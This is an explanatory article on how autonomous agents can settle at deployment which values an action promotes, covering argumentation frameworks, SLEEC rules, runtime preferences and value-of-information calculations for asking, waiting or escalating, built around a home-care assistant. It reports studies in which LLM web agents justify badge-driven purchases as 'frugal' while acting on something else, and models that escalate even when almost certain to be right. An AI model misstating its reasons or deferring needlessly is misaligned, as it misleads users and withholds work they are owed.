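# Letting autonomous agents settle value questions at deployment: clarification, norm learning and escalation

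## What does it mean to decide at deployment which values an action promotes?

An autonomous agent is a robot or program that chooses its own actions while carrying out a task for people. Some of those actions affect things people care about, such as privacy or safety. Designers can try to specify beforehand which actions help and which do harm, but the same action may help in one household and harm in another. The alternative is to let the agent settle the question during deployment, with the people around it.

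Suppose a home-care assistant looks after an elderly man who lives alone, and reminds him to take his medication. One evening he doesn't take it, and the assistant has to decide whether to tell his daughter. If he agreed last month that the assistant should keep her informed, telling her makes him safer without invading his privacy. If he never agreed to that, the same message may still make him safer, but it also invades his privacy and overrides a decision that was his to make.

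A value is something people consider worth protecting or advancing, such as privacy, safety or autonomy. An action promotes a value if the value is better served afterwards than before, and demotes it if the value is worse served. Value attribution means judging which values an action promotes or demotes in a particular situation.

### The attribution function

Attribution has a compact mathematical form. Take a situation s, an action a and a value v. An attribution function δ returns one of three marks:

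δ(s, a, v) = + if the action promotes the value, − if it demotes the value, and = if it does neither.

For the single action of telling the daughter about the missed medication, the marks come out like this:

| Value | The father agreed that she should know | The father did not agree |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | + | + |
| Privacy | = | − |
| Autonomy | + | − |

Someone could disagree slightly with this attribution and change the plus for autonomy to =, arguing that the message only carries out an arrangement the father made earlier.

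The function comes, with one difference, from *Action-Based Alternating Transition Systems for Arguments about Action* (Atkinson and Bench-Capon, 2007), a paper on how software agents can argue about what to do. The paper's version takes a value and two states of the world, one before the action and one after it. The two versions are compatible because the paper's model also fixes which state follows once everyone involved has acted. The result therefore depends on what other people do as well. The message makes the father safer only if his daughter acts on it. If she is on a long flight with her phone off, the + for safety becomes an =.

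The step between two states is marked, rather than the state the agent ends up in, because whether an action promotes a value also depends on where the agent started. *States, goals and values*, a later paper in the same line of work, notes for example that reaching a state in which one has $100 promotes wealth only if one had less before. Likewise, telling a daughter what she already knows promotes nothing.

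An assistant can arrive at the wrong mark in two ways. It may be wrong about the situation, for example because the father withdrew his agreement last week and told only the nurse. Or it may have the facts right but misjudge what follows from them. For example, the father agreed that his daughter should hear about "anything medical", by which he meant hospital visits, but the assistant counts a missed tablet as medical. Designers can also cause a wrong mark by leaving the father's agreement out of the facts the assistant tracks. The function then can't distinguish the two columns of the table, so at least one household gets the wrong answer every time.

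### Attribution and ordering

Value ordering is how much each value counts relative to the others. It is a separate question from attribution, though the two are easily confused.

Bench-Capon's *Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks* describes two people who disagree about income tax only because they rank equality and enterprise differently. One wants to raise the tax to promote equality, and the other wants to leave it unchanged because enterprise deserves its reward. Each can accept that the other has a good argument.

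People who hold the same values can disagree about whether an action promotes them. *States, goals and values* gives the example of Mary and Jane, who have each been offered a job in Australia that would make them rich and famous, but whose partners would stay in the UK. They hold the same values and may even rank them in the same order. But Jane's happiness depends on success, while Mary's depends on living near her partner, so Jane judges that the move would promote happiness and Mary judges that it would reduce it. Van der Weide, Dignum and colleagues give an even plainer case in *Arguing About Preferences And Decisions*, where one house-hunter finds living downtown fun and another finds that the noise and the lack of parking spoil the fun.

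In the home-care case, too, the daughter and her brother may both rank their father's privacy above nearly everything else and still disagree about this message, because she thinks of privacy as protection from strangers and he thinks of it as protection from family as well.

Atkinson and Bench-Capon place these disagreements at different stages of an agent's reasoning. They list seventeen critical questions that one can raise against a proposed action, and sort them into three stages. In the first, the agent formulates the problem by deciding what is relevant, including what counts as promoting a value. In the second, it works out which situation it is in. It needs a ranking of values only in the third, when it selects an action. The assistant is formulating the problem when it decides whether the father's agreement covers missed tablets. It is establishing the situation when it works out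 whether he ever gave that agreement, and selecting an action when it decides whether his safety is worth a breach of his privacy.

Research on care robots has tended to start by ranking values. On Robohub, researchers asked the public about a robot whose user, Annie, refuses her medication. Respondents indicated how far the robot may violate Annie's privacy and autonomy for the sake of her well-being, given various consequences for her health. The question is reasonable, but it presupposes that the robot's action would violate her privacy, which may not have been established in a real home.

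The difference affects what an agent learns from people's reactions. Suppose the father shrugs when he finds out that his daughter knows about the tablets. If the assistant treats the shrug as evidence about ordering, it concludes that he cares little about privacy, and next week it may discuss his bladder trouble with the neighbour. If it treats the shrug as evidence about attribution, it concludes only that telling this daughter about missed tablets does not invade his privacy. The second conclusion is safer to draw from a single shrug because it is narrower.

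Attribution and ordering are not completely separate, however. Suppose Mary and Jane persuade each other that success and separation both bear on happiness. The move to Australia now promotes happiness in one respect and demotes it in another, so each of them has to decide which respect counts for more in order to give the move a single mark. *States, goals and values* accepts that an agent may need priorities within a value as well as between values.

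A similar complication arises in *A Computational Framework for Human Values* (Osman and d'Inverno, 2024), which represents a value as a branching structure, with an abstract concept such as fairness at the top and properties that a computer can check at the bottom. Each item has a number for its importance. In the paper's running example, a concept's importance is the average of the importance of the more specific concepts beneath it. So if a community adds a new, less important meaning of fairness, the importance of fairness as a whole goes down, even if nobody intended that.

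The distinction holds despite these complications, because one can still ask whether this message invades the father's privacy without asking how to weigh his privacy against his safety.

### Where the formal idea comes from

The formal idea grew out of research on argumentation. In 1995 Phan Minh Dung proposed a framework that represents a debate as a set of arguments and the attacks between them. Bench-Capon added a set of values, a function that assigns to each argument the value it advances or defends, and a ranking of the values. In his model an attack fails if the audience ranks the value of the attacked argument above that of the attacking one. The model thus separates assigning values to arguments from ranking those values, although Bench-Capon was mostly interested in what happens when the ranking changes.

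Atkinson, Bench-Capon and McBurney (2006), in *Computational Representation of Practical Argument*, separated values from the goals that serve them. In their example, a man in Liverpool wants to catch a train to London because a friend is about to leave for Australia. He may justify the trip by the need to be in London by half past four, by the wish to see his friend, or by friendship. His justification affects which alternatives would be acceptable. If he is acting out of friendship, a telephone call and an apology may be enough. An assistant that has identified safety as the value at stake can likewise look for other ways to serve it, such as reminding the father again in half an hour.

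Van der Weide, Dignum and Meyer pointed out that earlier approaches assumed a function that supplies the marks, even though values are abstract and people interpret them in many ways. Several authors have tried to make the basis for the marks explicit. *Arguments about Values* (Verheij 2013) models arguments about whether accepting a claim promotes or demotes a value. *States, goals and values* replaces the bare marks with rules that state which change in the world earns a plus or a minus. Mary can then challenge Jane's rule, where before she could only note that Jane's mark differed from hers. The paper also lets each agent have its own rules, and holds that this will almost always be the right choice. If so, the attribution function also needs to take as input whose judgement it records, because the father's marks for the message may differ from his daughter's.

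A second approach starts from action languages, which describe an action by the facts that must hold before it and the facts it makes true or false. Wyner, Zurek and Stachura-Zurek (2024), in *Towards a Formalisation of Value-based Actions and Consequentialist Ethics*, object that a mark on a whole transition leaves it unclear which of the changed facts justify it. They instead attach values to individual propositions, using two functions. One records how important a value is to an agent in general, and the other records how the agent rates a proposition with respect to that value. A proposition is acceptable if its rating is at least as high as the importance of the value, and the agent may take only actions whose new facts are all acceptable.

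Suppose privacy has importance 2 for the father, and he rates "my daughter knows I missed my tablets" at 1 for privacy. The rating is lower than the importance, so the proposition fails and the assistant may not tell her. If he later accepts the idea and raises the rating to 2, the proposition passes. This changes the attribution but not the ordering, because the importance of privacy is still 2. A proposition must pass for every value, so a gain in safety cannot make up for a failure on privacy. Wyner and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is strict and mention more lenient versions.

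Other researchers build computational models in which a value's meaning can vary with its setting. Osman and d'Inverno worked with prospective users of uHelp, an app through which people find help with everyday tasks. For a community of single mothers, fairness meant that nobody should keep asking for help without ever offering it. That standard made no sense in a community that supported older people, who mostly ask for help and do not volunteer, so fairness there came to mean dividing the work evenly among the volunteers. A request from someone who has never volunteered would count against fairness in the first community but not in the second.

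In *CAVA*, McKinlay, Hoffmann and colleagues make such changes of setting an explicit part of the model. They link values to observable features of the environment. A context is a set of conditions, plus the links and priorities to add or remove when those conditions hold. A more specific context overrides a more general one. In the father's home, a context that applies when he has agreed could remove the link between his daughter's knowledge and his privacy, but someone must already have thought of that context and written it down.

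### Before release and in use

Design time is the period before a system's release, and deployment time is the period when it is in use among particular people. The models above mostly rely on a person to supply the marks, or the rules that generate them, in advance.

In *Value-based Practical Reasoning* (Luo, Liao and Gabbay, 2022), a robot has to fetch medicine from a pharmacy. It can cut through a neighbour's garden, which demotes the neighbour's privacy. It can cross the road away from the crosswalk, which demotes its own safety. Or it can use the crosswalk and then step into water, which is bad for its condition. The robot ranks safety first, its own condition second and privacy last, and on that ranking the safety argument for the wet route withstands every objection. This reasoning starts from the marks on the map that show which values each route promotes or demotes. If the neighbour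 told everyone years ago to use the garden path, the minus for privacy is a mistake, and the only objection to the shortcut disappears.

To decide at deployment which values an action promotes is to leave that question open at release and have the agent answer it for the particular place and people involved. One reason to do this is that, as Atkinson and colleagues observe, designers fix an agent's options in advance, while unforeseen consequences can arise at any time. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2025) reviews 172 papers and likewise defines value alignment as an ongoing process between people and agents.

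Much of what an agent needs to know in a home or a workplace consists of norms. A norm is a shared standard of what a group permits, which its members uphold through sanctions, meaning any visible negative reaction to a violation, from a frown to a penalty. Oren's *Argument Schemes for Normative Practical Reasoning* uses the same kind of transition system as Atkinson and Bench-Capon to represent obligations, prohibitions, and the permissions that create exceptions to them. The father's household might have a general norm against passing on news about his health, with a permission for his daughter. If the father frowns when the assistant mentions his tablets to a visitor, that is evidence that the permission doesn't extend to the visitor.

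An agent has three main ways to settle an open mark. It can ask a clarifying question, which means asking a person, before it acts, something whose answer could change the action. It can learn the local norms from how people respond to what it and others do. Or it can escalate, which means passing the case to someone, such as the father's nurse, who has more authority or knowledge than the person at hand.

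These methods have drawbacks. Asking questions imposes a query burden, meaning that it takes people's time and attention and delays the task. People who want to mislead the agent can manipulate what it learns, and so can the agent itself if its own actions influence what it will learn. What the agent learns can also drift from its designers' intent. For example, a household might gradually teach the assistant that nobody outside the house ever needs to hear about a missed tablet.

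## Why leave the question open at design time, and what must designers still fix?

Designers who leave an attribution open at release give up something useful. Other people can inspect a rule written beforehand, test it, and hold its authors to account. An agent that makes up its mind in somebody's kitchen is harder to check. Deferral therefore needs an argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Whether an action promotes a value depends on the context.
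2. Designers cannot list all the relevant contexts before release.
3. The people an action affects differ in what they count as serving or harming a value.
4. The facts that designers lack become available once the system is in use.
5. So the agent should settle at least some attributions in use.

### How well the premises hold up

Dependence on context is the easiest premise to accept. *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values* (Tzeng and Dignum, 2025) gives the example of a polluting factory, which one person defends because its jobs are good for the community and another opposes because its pollution is bad for the community. Both argue from the same abstract value. The premise has limits, since Tzeng and Dignum also point out that a robot vacuum cleaner can do its job without considering anyone's values. Nor does the premise support deferral on its own, because a rule can take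 context into account. For example, a designer could write the rule "Tell the daughter only if her father has agreed" before deployment.

The case for leaving value questions open at design time therefore depends heavily on the claim that nobody can list the contexts in advance. Tzeng and Dignum argue that embedding values in rules takes an exhaustive set of conditions, which is a little too strong. Ten yes-or-no facts about a household combine into 1,024 situations, but a rule with three exceptions can sort all of them into four groups. The harder problem is that a situation may depend on a fact nobody thought to track.

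Designers can find more of these facts before deployment than one might expect. *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (Silva Junior, Marsso and colleagues, 2026) holds that a value's implications often emerge only after deployment. Yet in its own case study, of a network of body sensors that monitors a patient's health, an automated checker found an unexpected conflict beforehand. If the patient withdraws consent to full monitoring while the system is tracking him outdoors, one rule forbids the tracking and another requires it. Two requirements engineers and the system's own engineer negotiated a solution. Switching off the sensors would have compromised the system, so they agreed to anonymise the data, change how the system transmits it, and drop the restriction on outdoor tracking.

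No patient took part in that session. Three specialists answered, on the patient's behalf, whether anonymised tracking still invades the privacy of someone who has asked for less tracking, which is a question of attribution. The case is evidence against the claim that designers can't foresee such situations, but it supports the premise that the people affected may see them differently.

A settings form at installation could record many of these differences. It works when the designers anticipated the question and the answer stays the same. The father may change his mind, though, or find out what he thinks about a missed tablet only when he has missed one. Differences between people also complicate deferral, because an agent that leaves a question open still needs to know whose answer to use. Tzeng and Dignum list six groups whose values might count: direct users, those who decide to deploy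 the system, those its decisions affect, the majority of society, vulnerable groups and policymakers.

The premise about missing facts is the weakest. The father can tell the assistant what he agreed to only if he is awake, remembers it and is willing to talk. Other facts become available too late to help. His anger on learning about the message is good evidence that it invaded his privacy, but by then his daughter has read it.

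With these corrections, the argument still supports deferral, but in fewer cases. It applies to attributions that depend on something that designers did not foresee or that varies from person to person, provided somebody can supply the missing fact in time. It also assumes that the agent's way of finding out is more reliable than the designers' best guess, which only experiments can establish.

### Preferences as runtime requirements

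Software engineers normally write down a system's requirements, which state what it must do, before they build it. *The Runtime Dimension of Ethics in Self-Adaptive Systems* (Autili, Memon and colleagues, 2026) proposes treating people's ethical preferences as runtime requirements, which the system elicits, represents and revises while it operates.

They set limits on these preferences using the philosopher Luciano Floridi's distinction between hard and soft ethics. Hard ethics consists of the non-negotiable constraints that law, regulation and safety impose. Soft ethics concerns the choices that remain open within those constraints, where several courses of action may be defensible, and only these choices can be revised during use.

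Their example is an environmental monitoring drone that adjusts its flight paths, sensors and data collection as it goes. Aviation safety rules and airspace regulations are hard constraints. Within them, the drone has to trade data quality against the privacy of people living nearby and the disturbance to wildlife. Flying more often gives better data but intrudes more on privacy and disturbs wildlife more. Residents may expect more privacy near their homes than visitors do in a nature reserve, and the acceptable amount of disturbance may change with the season.

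The paper has no formula for this, but its structure is easy to write down. Let H(s) be the set of actions that law and safety allow in situation s, and let P be the preferences the system currently holds. The system chooses an action from H(s) that P supports. It then receives feedback f and revises its preferences:

P(new) = U(P, f)

Designers of a conventional system fix both H and P. Under this proposal, they fix H and the update procedure U, and leave P to be filled in later. Autili and colleagues call the places left for preferences "empty slots" and the specifications that govern this process ethical meta-requirements. These meta-requirements prescribe how the system acquires, represents, updates and enforces preferences, including how it detects conflicts between them.

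Their term "ethical preferences" covers both attribution (whether a blurred picture of a garden invades privacy at all) and ordering (how much privacy to give up for better data). An update procedure should distinguish between them, as with the father's shrug.

The boundary is also less sharp than the drone example suggests. Suppose the law forbids sharing the father's health data without his consent. Someone still has to determine whether his remark last month about "anything medical" was consent to this message. A hard constraint can thus contain an open question, and designers would need to say who may settle it.

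Autili and colleagues present a research agenda and say they offer no concrete solution. They report no experiment, so the drone is only an illustration. They leave open how a system can learn from feedback without inviting manipulation, and how people who are affected only indirectly can have a say without making adaptation impractically slow. It is also unclear whether fixed limits would keep learned preferences from drifting.

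### What rules with exceptions can handle

The main alternative is to write better rules. Researchers have developed a rule format for social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural (SLEEC) requirements. Each rule has a trigger, a default response, and exceptions that may have their own responses.

*Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (2026) gives a common example about a care robot. When the user tells it to open the curtains, the robot does so unless the user is undressed, in which case it leaves them closed and explains why. If the undressed user is also highly distressed, it opens them after all. The exception for undress is an attribution, made in advance, that opening the curtains exposes an undressed user, though it is normally harmless. The exception for distress reads more like an ordering, since relieving the distress takes priority over avoiding the exposure. In all these cases the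 robot has to observe the user's state, but it doesn't have to ask anything.

The home-care case fits the same format:

- WHEN the father misses his medication, THEN tell his daughter,
- UNLESS he has not agreed to that, IN WHICH CASE remind him again,
- UNLESS he has already had two reminders, IN WHICH CASE alert the nurse.

This rule treats the household where the father agreed differently from the one where he did not, and the assistant does not have to ask him anything at the moment of decision. If the designers know which facts matter and the assistant can observe them, asking would only waste the father's time.

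Rules of this kind also allow checks that would be hard to run on an agent's unwritten habits. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* (2023) translates them into classical logic so standard reasoning software can work out what a robot ought to do, though the paper adds that the whole system still needs an ethical review. In *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026) show how such a check exposes a conflict. Their home-care robot calls emergency support when it finds someone on the floor, but must wait some minutes if the person does not assent. Another rule requires it to call within two minutes of a smoke alarm. If someone falls and refuses help, and the alarm then goes off, the first rule can block the call about the fire. Calinescu and colleagues suggest cutting the waiting period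 to one minute.

The robot can respect a refusal only because its designers gave it a way to check for assent. They must also decide what the check returns when the man on the floor doesn't answer. If silence counts as not assenting, the robot delays helping someone who may be unconscious.

Rules set at design time can be changed after deployment. *A Process to Enforce Ethical Requirements of Autonomous Systems at Runtime* (De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues, 2026) describes a process called SLEEC@run.time. Ethicists, lawyers and other experts first agree on the rules. Engineers turn these into an executable formal model, check it for conflicts, and build an enforcement system around the robot. In operation, one component translates sensor readings into the conditions that the rules mention. A second runs the model to determine which obligations apply, and a third turns these into tasks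 for the robot. When the experts add, remove or revise a rule, they can upload the new model while the system is running.

This differs from deferral in who decides. De Sanctis and colleagues state that SLEEC rules express socially recognised values and norms, not the preferences of individual users. The father can't change a rule by objecting to it, and his objection could at most prompt the experts to reassess the ruleset.

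*Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues, 2026) describes the same group's test of the approach on a humanoid robot that supports diabetic patients in a rehabilitation centre. One of the robot's nine rules applies when a patient stops exercising. By default, the robot waits a minute and shows the next exercise. If the patient has done too few repetitions, it offers encouragement. If it has already encouraged him, it asks through a screen how he is and what he would like, such as a longer rest. If the exercises have caused a physical problem, it suspends the session and alerts a nurse.

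A fixed rule can include a question, and even an escalation, at a point the designers chose. The robot checks for physical problems only after it has encouraged the patient. This order is meant to avoid needless interruptions, and the robot's ordinary programming handles severe problems. But the robot may still encourage a patient with a moderately sore knee before asking about the knee.

De Sanctis and colleagues report that their system kept to its rules with negligible delay, both in simulation and on a real robot. This shows that a robot can follow such rules in operation. To assess whether the rules suit a particular patient, the researchers relied on feedback from experts.

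The format's weak point is its conditions. One rule in the SLEEC@run.time paper governs a firefighting drone that normally sounds an alarm when its camera starts. If someone is nearby, the drone flies home instead to spare them the noise, unless the temperature is above 35 degrees. The rule treats that temperature as a sign of fire, so a hot summer afternoon would count as a fire too. In the father's home, the rule about his daughter depends on the condition that he has agreed. A computer needs a yes or a no there, and his remark about "anything medical" is neither. The attribution question has moved from the rule into the condition, where it is easier to overlook.

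Rules and deferral can therefore work together. An enforcement system could keep the robot within the limits experts have set, while the agent asks the father what his agreement covered. Gianluca Filippone contributed to both the SLEEC@run.time papers and the argument for runtime preferences.

### Does deferral only move the designers' choice?

A sceptic can reply that designers still have to make decisions. Instead of deciding whether telling the daughter invades her father's privacy, they now decide whom to ask, when to ask, and what to do with the answer. If the daughter thinks the message is harmless and the father does not, designers effectively choose the answer by choosing which of them to ask.

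Autili and colleagues concede much of this. They note that decisions about who takes part in a negotiation, how it represents people, and what information it discloses all affect whether the outcome is fair and legitimate. For the home-care assistant, the designers would have to fix at least the following:

| What the designers fix | A possible choice for the father's home |
|---|---|
| Whose answer counts | The father's on his privacy, the nurse's on whether a missed tablet is dangerous |
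| When to raise the question | Before the first message about his health to any new person |
| What silence means | No message to the daughter, but a call to the nurse after a second missed dose |
| How long an answer holds | Until he withdraws it or his medication changes |
| What no answer can change | The legal limits on sharing his health data |

The objection is right that these choices are value-laden, but they require different knowledge from the questions left open. A designer can decide that the father has the final say about his own privacy without knowing what he will say, and the same decision works for a household where the father gives the opposite answer. Designers are better placed to make that choice than to guess what thousands of fathers meant by "anything medical".

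The drawback is that a mistake in these choices is repeated wherever the assistant is used. If the designers let the daughter answer for her father, the assistant will go wrong in every home where the two disagree, and it will still record that it consulted someone. The objection is a good reason for designers to publish and test these choices, but not to go back to guessing the answers.

### Could a capable model work out the effect by itself?

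Another objection is that asking questions may be unnecessary. Large language models are trained on a great deal of text about privacy, safety and family life, so perhaps they only need to be told which values matter and can infer how each action affects those values.

Gebreegziabher, Yoo and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this in *The Behavioral Fabric of LLM-Powered GUI Agents*. They built six websites modelled on services such as Amazon and Airbnb, and set web agents 14 everyday tasks, such as buying milk or booking a flight. The agents acted for Sarah, a fictional 30-year-old. In some runs, the instructions named and defined one of her values, such as frugality or tradition. In others, they gave a more concrete preference, such as vegan products, and in the rest they gave neither. They used GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4, DeepSeek V3.1 and OpenAI's Operator, and analysed the 427 runs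 that reached the final page, about three-quarters of the total.

Naming a value changed what the agents did. They chose organic products when the value was universalism, which the instructions defined as concern for all people and for nature, and looked for family-owned cafés when Sarah valued tradition. The objection is partly right, because a model can often connect an abstract value to a concrete option without help.

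However, the connection broke easily on sites that displayed badges for discounts and bestsellers. When Sarah valued frugality and wanted headphones, the agents consistently chose the first pair with a discount badge, even when comparable pairs without a badge cost less, and they justified the purchase as frugal. In value-guided runs, GPT-4o took an average of 2.6 steps on tasks with badges and 5.9 on tasks without them. Only six of the 14 tasks had badges, so part of that gap may come from the tasks themselves, but a regression that controlled for task type also found shorter runs with badges. For Operator, the drop was smaller and not statistically significant.

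Agents also named a value correctly and then acted on something else. When the value was tradition, for example, some agents said they would look for long-established cafés, but then filtered for ratings above four stars and picked the first result. In another case, an agent reasoned that organic milk was innovative. So if the home-care assistant fluently explains why a message respects the father's privacy, that is weak evidence that the message does.

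Runs that matched Sarah's stated value took on average 1.8 more steps than runs that contradicted it. This link is modest, so it is weak evidence that more deliberation produces better attributions. Gebreegziabher and colleagues report an effect size of 0.13, but their test statistic implies about 0.03, meaning that whether a run matched her value accounts for about 3 per cent of the variation in the number of steps.

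If designers leave an "empty slot" in the design and nobody fills it, the agent will follow the model's own habits. In the runs without any stated value, the agents leaned towards cheap and highly rated products, and every carton of milk they bought was among the cheapest 40 per cent.

These results don't settle the objection. Newer, stronger models may be harder to distract with a red badge. The study gave Sarah one value at a time, kept it constant throughout the task, and used one simple style of instruction. The father's case involves three values, and his view may change mid-conversation. The researchers also decided what would count as serving each value. They could check whether an agent picked up the usual signs of frugality, but they had no real Sarah to ask whether the purchase fit her own idea of it.

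A better model would make fewer mistakes like the headphone one, but it still could not infer from general knowledge that the father withdrew his agreement last week and told only the nurse. The web agents worked alone from their opening instructions, so the study does not measure how many of their errors a single question to Sarah would have prevented.

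## When should an agent ask instead of acting or escalating?

Sarah could have answered a question in a few seconds, and her answer might have saved her from the wrong headphones. But an agent that asked her about every click would be useless. An agent can decide whether a question is worth asking by comparing what it expects to achieve by acting now with what it expects to achieve after hearing the answer. The difference is the value of information, an idea that *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) traces to Lindley in 1956 and Howard in 1966.

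### What an answer is worth

Let b be the agent's belief, which gives a probability to each way things might stand, and let U(θ, a) be the utility of action a if θ is the case. Utility is a number for how good the outcome is. If the agent acts now, the best it can expect is

V(b) = max over a of Σ b(θ) U(θ, a)

An answer y to a question q changes the belief to b_y, and the agent then picks the best action for its new belief. Before it asks, it can therefore expect

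V(b, q) = Σ P(y) V(b_y), summed over the possible answers.

An agent should ask a question only if the expected benefit of the answer outweighs the burden of asking. That benefit is V(b, q) − V(b), where V(b) is the expected value of acting on the agent's current beliefs b, and V(b, q) is the expected value of acting after hearing the answer to question q. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies this rule to agents built on language models.

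For the home-care assistant, suppose the utilities are as follows:

| | The father agreed | The father did not agree |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the daughter | +4 | −10 |
| Say nothing | −2 | 0 |

The assistant believes with probability 0.7 that he agreed. Telling her now has an expected value of 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × (−10) = −0.2, and saying nothing has an expected value of 0.7 × (−2) = −1.4. If it had to act at once, it should tell her, even though the expected result is slightly bad.

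Now suppose the assistant can ask the father first, and he always answers correctly. It tells the daughter if he says yes and keeps quiet if he says no, which is worth 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 0 = 2.8. Asking is therefore worth 2.8 − (−0.2) = 3.0. All of this gain comes from the 30 per cent of cases in which he says no, because the assistant acts differently only in those cases.

People misremember, though. If the father gives the wrong answer one time in ten, he says yes 66 per cent of the time, and the assistant then tells the daughter. Those cases contribute 0.63 × 4 − 0.03 × 10 = 2.22, and the cases in which he says no contribute 0.07 × (−2) = −0.14. The total is 2.08, so the question is now worth 2.28.

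A question is usually worth less to an agent that is already fairly sure. If the assistant believes with probability 0.95 that the father had agreed, telling the daughter now is worth 3.3, and a perfect answer raises that only to 3.8, a gain of 0.5. If the father also answers wrongly one time in ten, the question is worth nothing, because the assistant would send the message whatever he said. After a "no", it would still believe with probability 0.68 that he had agreed, and with these utilities telling her is the better choice whenever that probability exceeds 0.625.

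Most people would find that result alarming. The calculation treats the father's answer only as evidence of what happened last month. That is reasonable if the question is "Did you agree to this?", since the assistant may have better evidence than his memory. But if the question is "May I tell her?", his "no" withdraws permission, and the right-hand column applies from then on. The formula can handle this, but designers have to specify that the answer changes the situation as well as providing evidence about it.

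Leaving aside the downsides of asking, information never has negative value for an agent that updates its beliefs correctly and maximises expected utility, because the agent can always ignore the answer. *Adding Decision Problem Makes Information More Valuable* (2026) states this formally. But the downsides can include more than the use of someone's time. If the assistant asks the daughter whether her father wants her to know about missed tablets, she learns from the question that he has missed some.

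### Why a fixed confidence threshold goes wrong

Asking whenever confidence falls below a fixed level, such as 90 per cent, is simpler but ignores the stakes. In the father's case, a perfect answer is worth 10 × (1 − p) once the belief p is above 0.625. If asking lowers utility by 0.2, the assistant should therefore ask until it is 98 per cent sure. If the news were instead that he skipped his crossword, and every other utility were a tenth as large, it should stop asking at 80 per cent. With a 90 per cent threshold, the assistant would ask too few questions about the tablets and too many about the crossword.

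An agent's level of confidence also doesn't show which mistake it might make. A perfect answer is worth 0.5 if the assistant is 95 per cent sure that the father agreed, but 0.3 if it is 95 per cent sure that he did not, because wrongly keeping quiet does less harm than wrongly telling.

A threshold works if it moves with the stakes. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, consider an agent that can carry out its own decision or pass it to a person. They show that a well-calibrated agent minimises expected cost by escalating when its probability of being right is below

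1 − (cost of escalating / cost of an error)

An agent is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often it is right. With costs of 0.2 and 10, the formula gives the 98 per cent found above.

They then measured the thresholds that eight language models use when none is specified. The tasks came from records of human decisions about hotel bookings, loans, toxic comments and films. Each model received a hint stating how accurate a simple prediction rule was, made its prediction, and chose whether to escalate. The accuracy at which a model escalated half the time ranged from 53 per cent for GPT-5-mini to over 100 per cent for Llama 3.3 70B. A figure above 100 means that, on the fitted line, the model would escalate more than half the time even if it were certain to be right.

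Stating the stakes did not always correct this. When the prompt said that an error was four times as bad as escalating, Qwen3.5-9B made the right choice in 63.9 per cent of cases, up from 62.0 per cent. Adding extended reasoning raised this to 78.8 per cent. Fine-tuning produced almost perfect choices as long as the prompt contained the accuracy hint, but an agent has no such hint when it must work out what the father meant by "anything medical".

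In a side test on moral dilemmas, the six models that took part escalated 68 to 100 per cent of the time, and the hint made little difference. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju read this as appropriate uncertainty, but the models may also have been reacting to the subject matter. An assistant that escalated whenever something resembled an ethical question would escalate trivial matters too.

Another shortcut, asking whatever reduces uncertainty most, can waste questions because a fact can be uncertain, and even important, without affecting what the agent should do. Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *From Questions to Decisions*, give the example of a sweet factory. A change in the price of glucose syrup lowers the day's profit but leaves the best blend the same, so a planner gains nothing by asking about it. Asking about the price of maltose can help, because a change in that price alters the best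 blend.

Their benchmark contains 43 planning tasks. Many of the missing facts that change the best plan are paired with a look-alike that doesn't. In one task, the first vehicle's 10:00 return deadline affects the best plan, but the second vehicle's 10:40 deadline doesn't. Models that regularly asked questions uncovered 39 to 52 per cent of the facts that mattered and 32 to 41 per cent of the look-alikes. On the larger tasks, they were no more likely to uncover the facts that mattered than the look-alikes.

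The benchmark also shows that an agent that looks only one question ahead, valuing each question separately, can miss a pair of questions that are worth asking together. In the same task, a 25-minute limit on rides changes nothing by itself but matters once the planner knows the other facts, and whether the daughter has her phone on matters only if the assistant may tell her.

### Escalation as a choice of whom to ask

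The same calculation covers escalation if we treat it as asking someone more reliable, with a larger penalty for asking. Suppose the father errs one time in ten and the penalty for asking him is 0.2, while a supervising nurse is never wrong and the penalty for asking her is 1.5. At the original stakes, asking the father is better, with a net value of 2.28 − 0.2 = 2.08 against 3.0 − 1.5 = 1.5 for the nurse. If the utility of every outcome is five times as large and the penalties stay the same, asking the nurse is better, with a net value of 13.5 against 11.2.

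The assistant can also ask the father first and call the nurse only if he says no:

| Stakes | Father only | Nurse only | Father, then nurse if he says no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.08 | 1.50 | 1.99 |
| Doubled | 4.36 | 4.50 | 4.69 |
| Five times | 11.20 | 13.50 | 12.79 |

The combination is best when the stakes are doubled. If the father says "yes", too little doubt remains to justify the nurse's time. If he says "no", there is still a 21 per cent chance that he did agree and that keeping quiet would be a mistake, so it is worth having the nurse check. This again assumes that the question is about what he agreed to in the past, because the nurse has nothing to check if he is refusing permission now.

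An agent shouldn't escalate to someone less reliable than itself. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, studies a small language model that can hand a task to a larger one while it is still working. At the last step, the small model should hand over if its chance of success is below

q − γ/L

where q is the helper's reliability, γ the price of the handover and L the loss from a wrong answer. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's formula is the case in which the helper is always right. As the stakes grow, the threshold rises towards q but never passes it.

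This matters for value questions because the person with authority can be a less reliable judge. The nurse may be infallible about what the signed form says and still be a worse judge than the father of whether the message would invade his privacy. Escalating that question to her would then take more effort than asking him and produce a worse answer.

### Waiting and acting first

Suppose the father is asleep. The assistant can tell the daughter now, call the nurse now, or wait and ask him in the morning. Waiting has an advantage that the table of utilities doesn't show, which is that the assistant can still send the message tomorrow but can't take it back once sent.

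If the delay does no harm, waiting for the father's fallible answer is worth 2.08 − 0.2 = 1.88, and calling the nurse now is worth 2.8 − 1.5 = 1.3. The assistant should therefore wait unless the harm from the delay exceeds 0.58. If the nurse can't be reached either, waiting is better than telling the daughter at once unless that harm exceeds 2.08. Delaying a vitamin tablet probably does almost no harm, but delaying a drug the father needs within hours may do more harm than either limit. The assistant would then be saying nothing while his safety gets worse, so it should count waiting as an action like any other.

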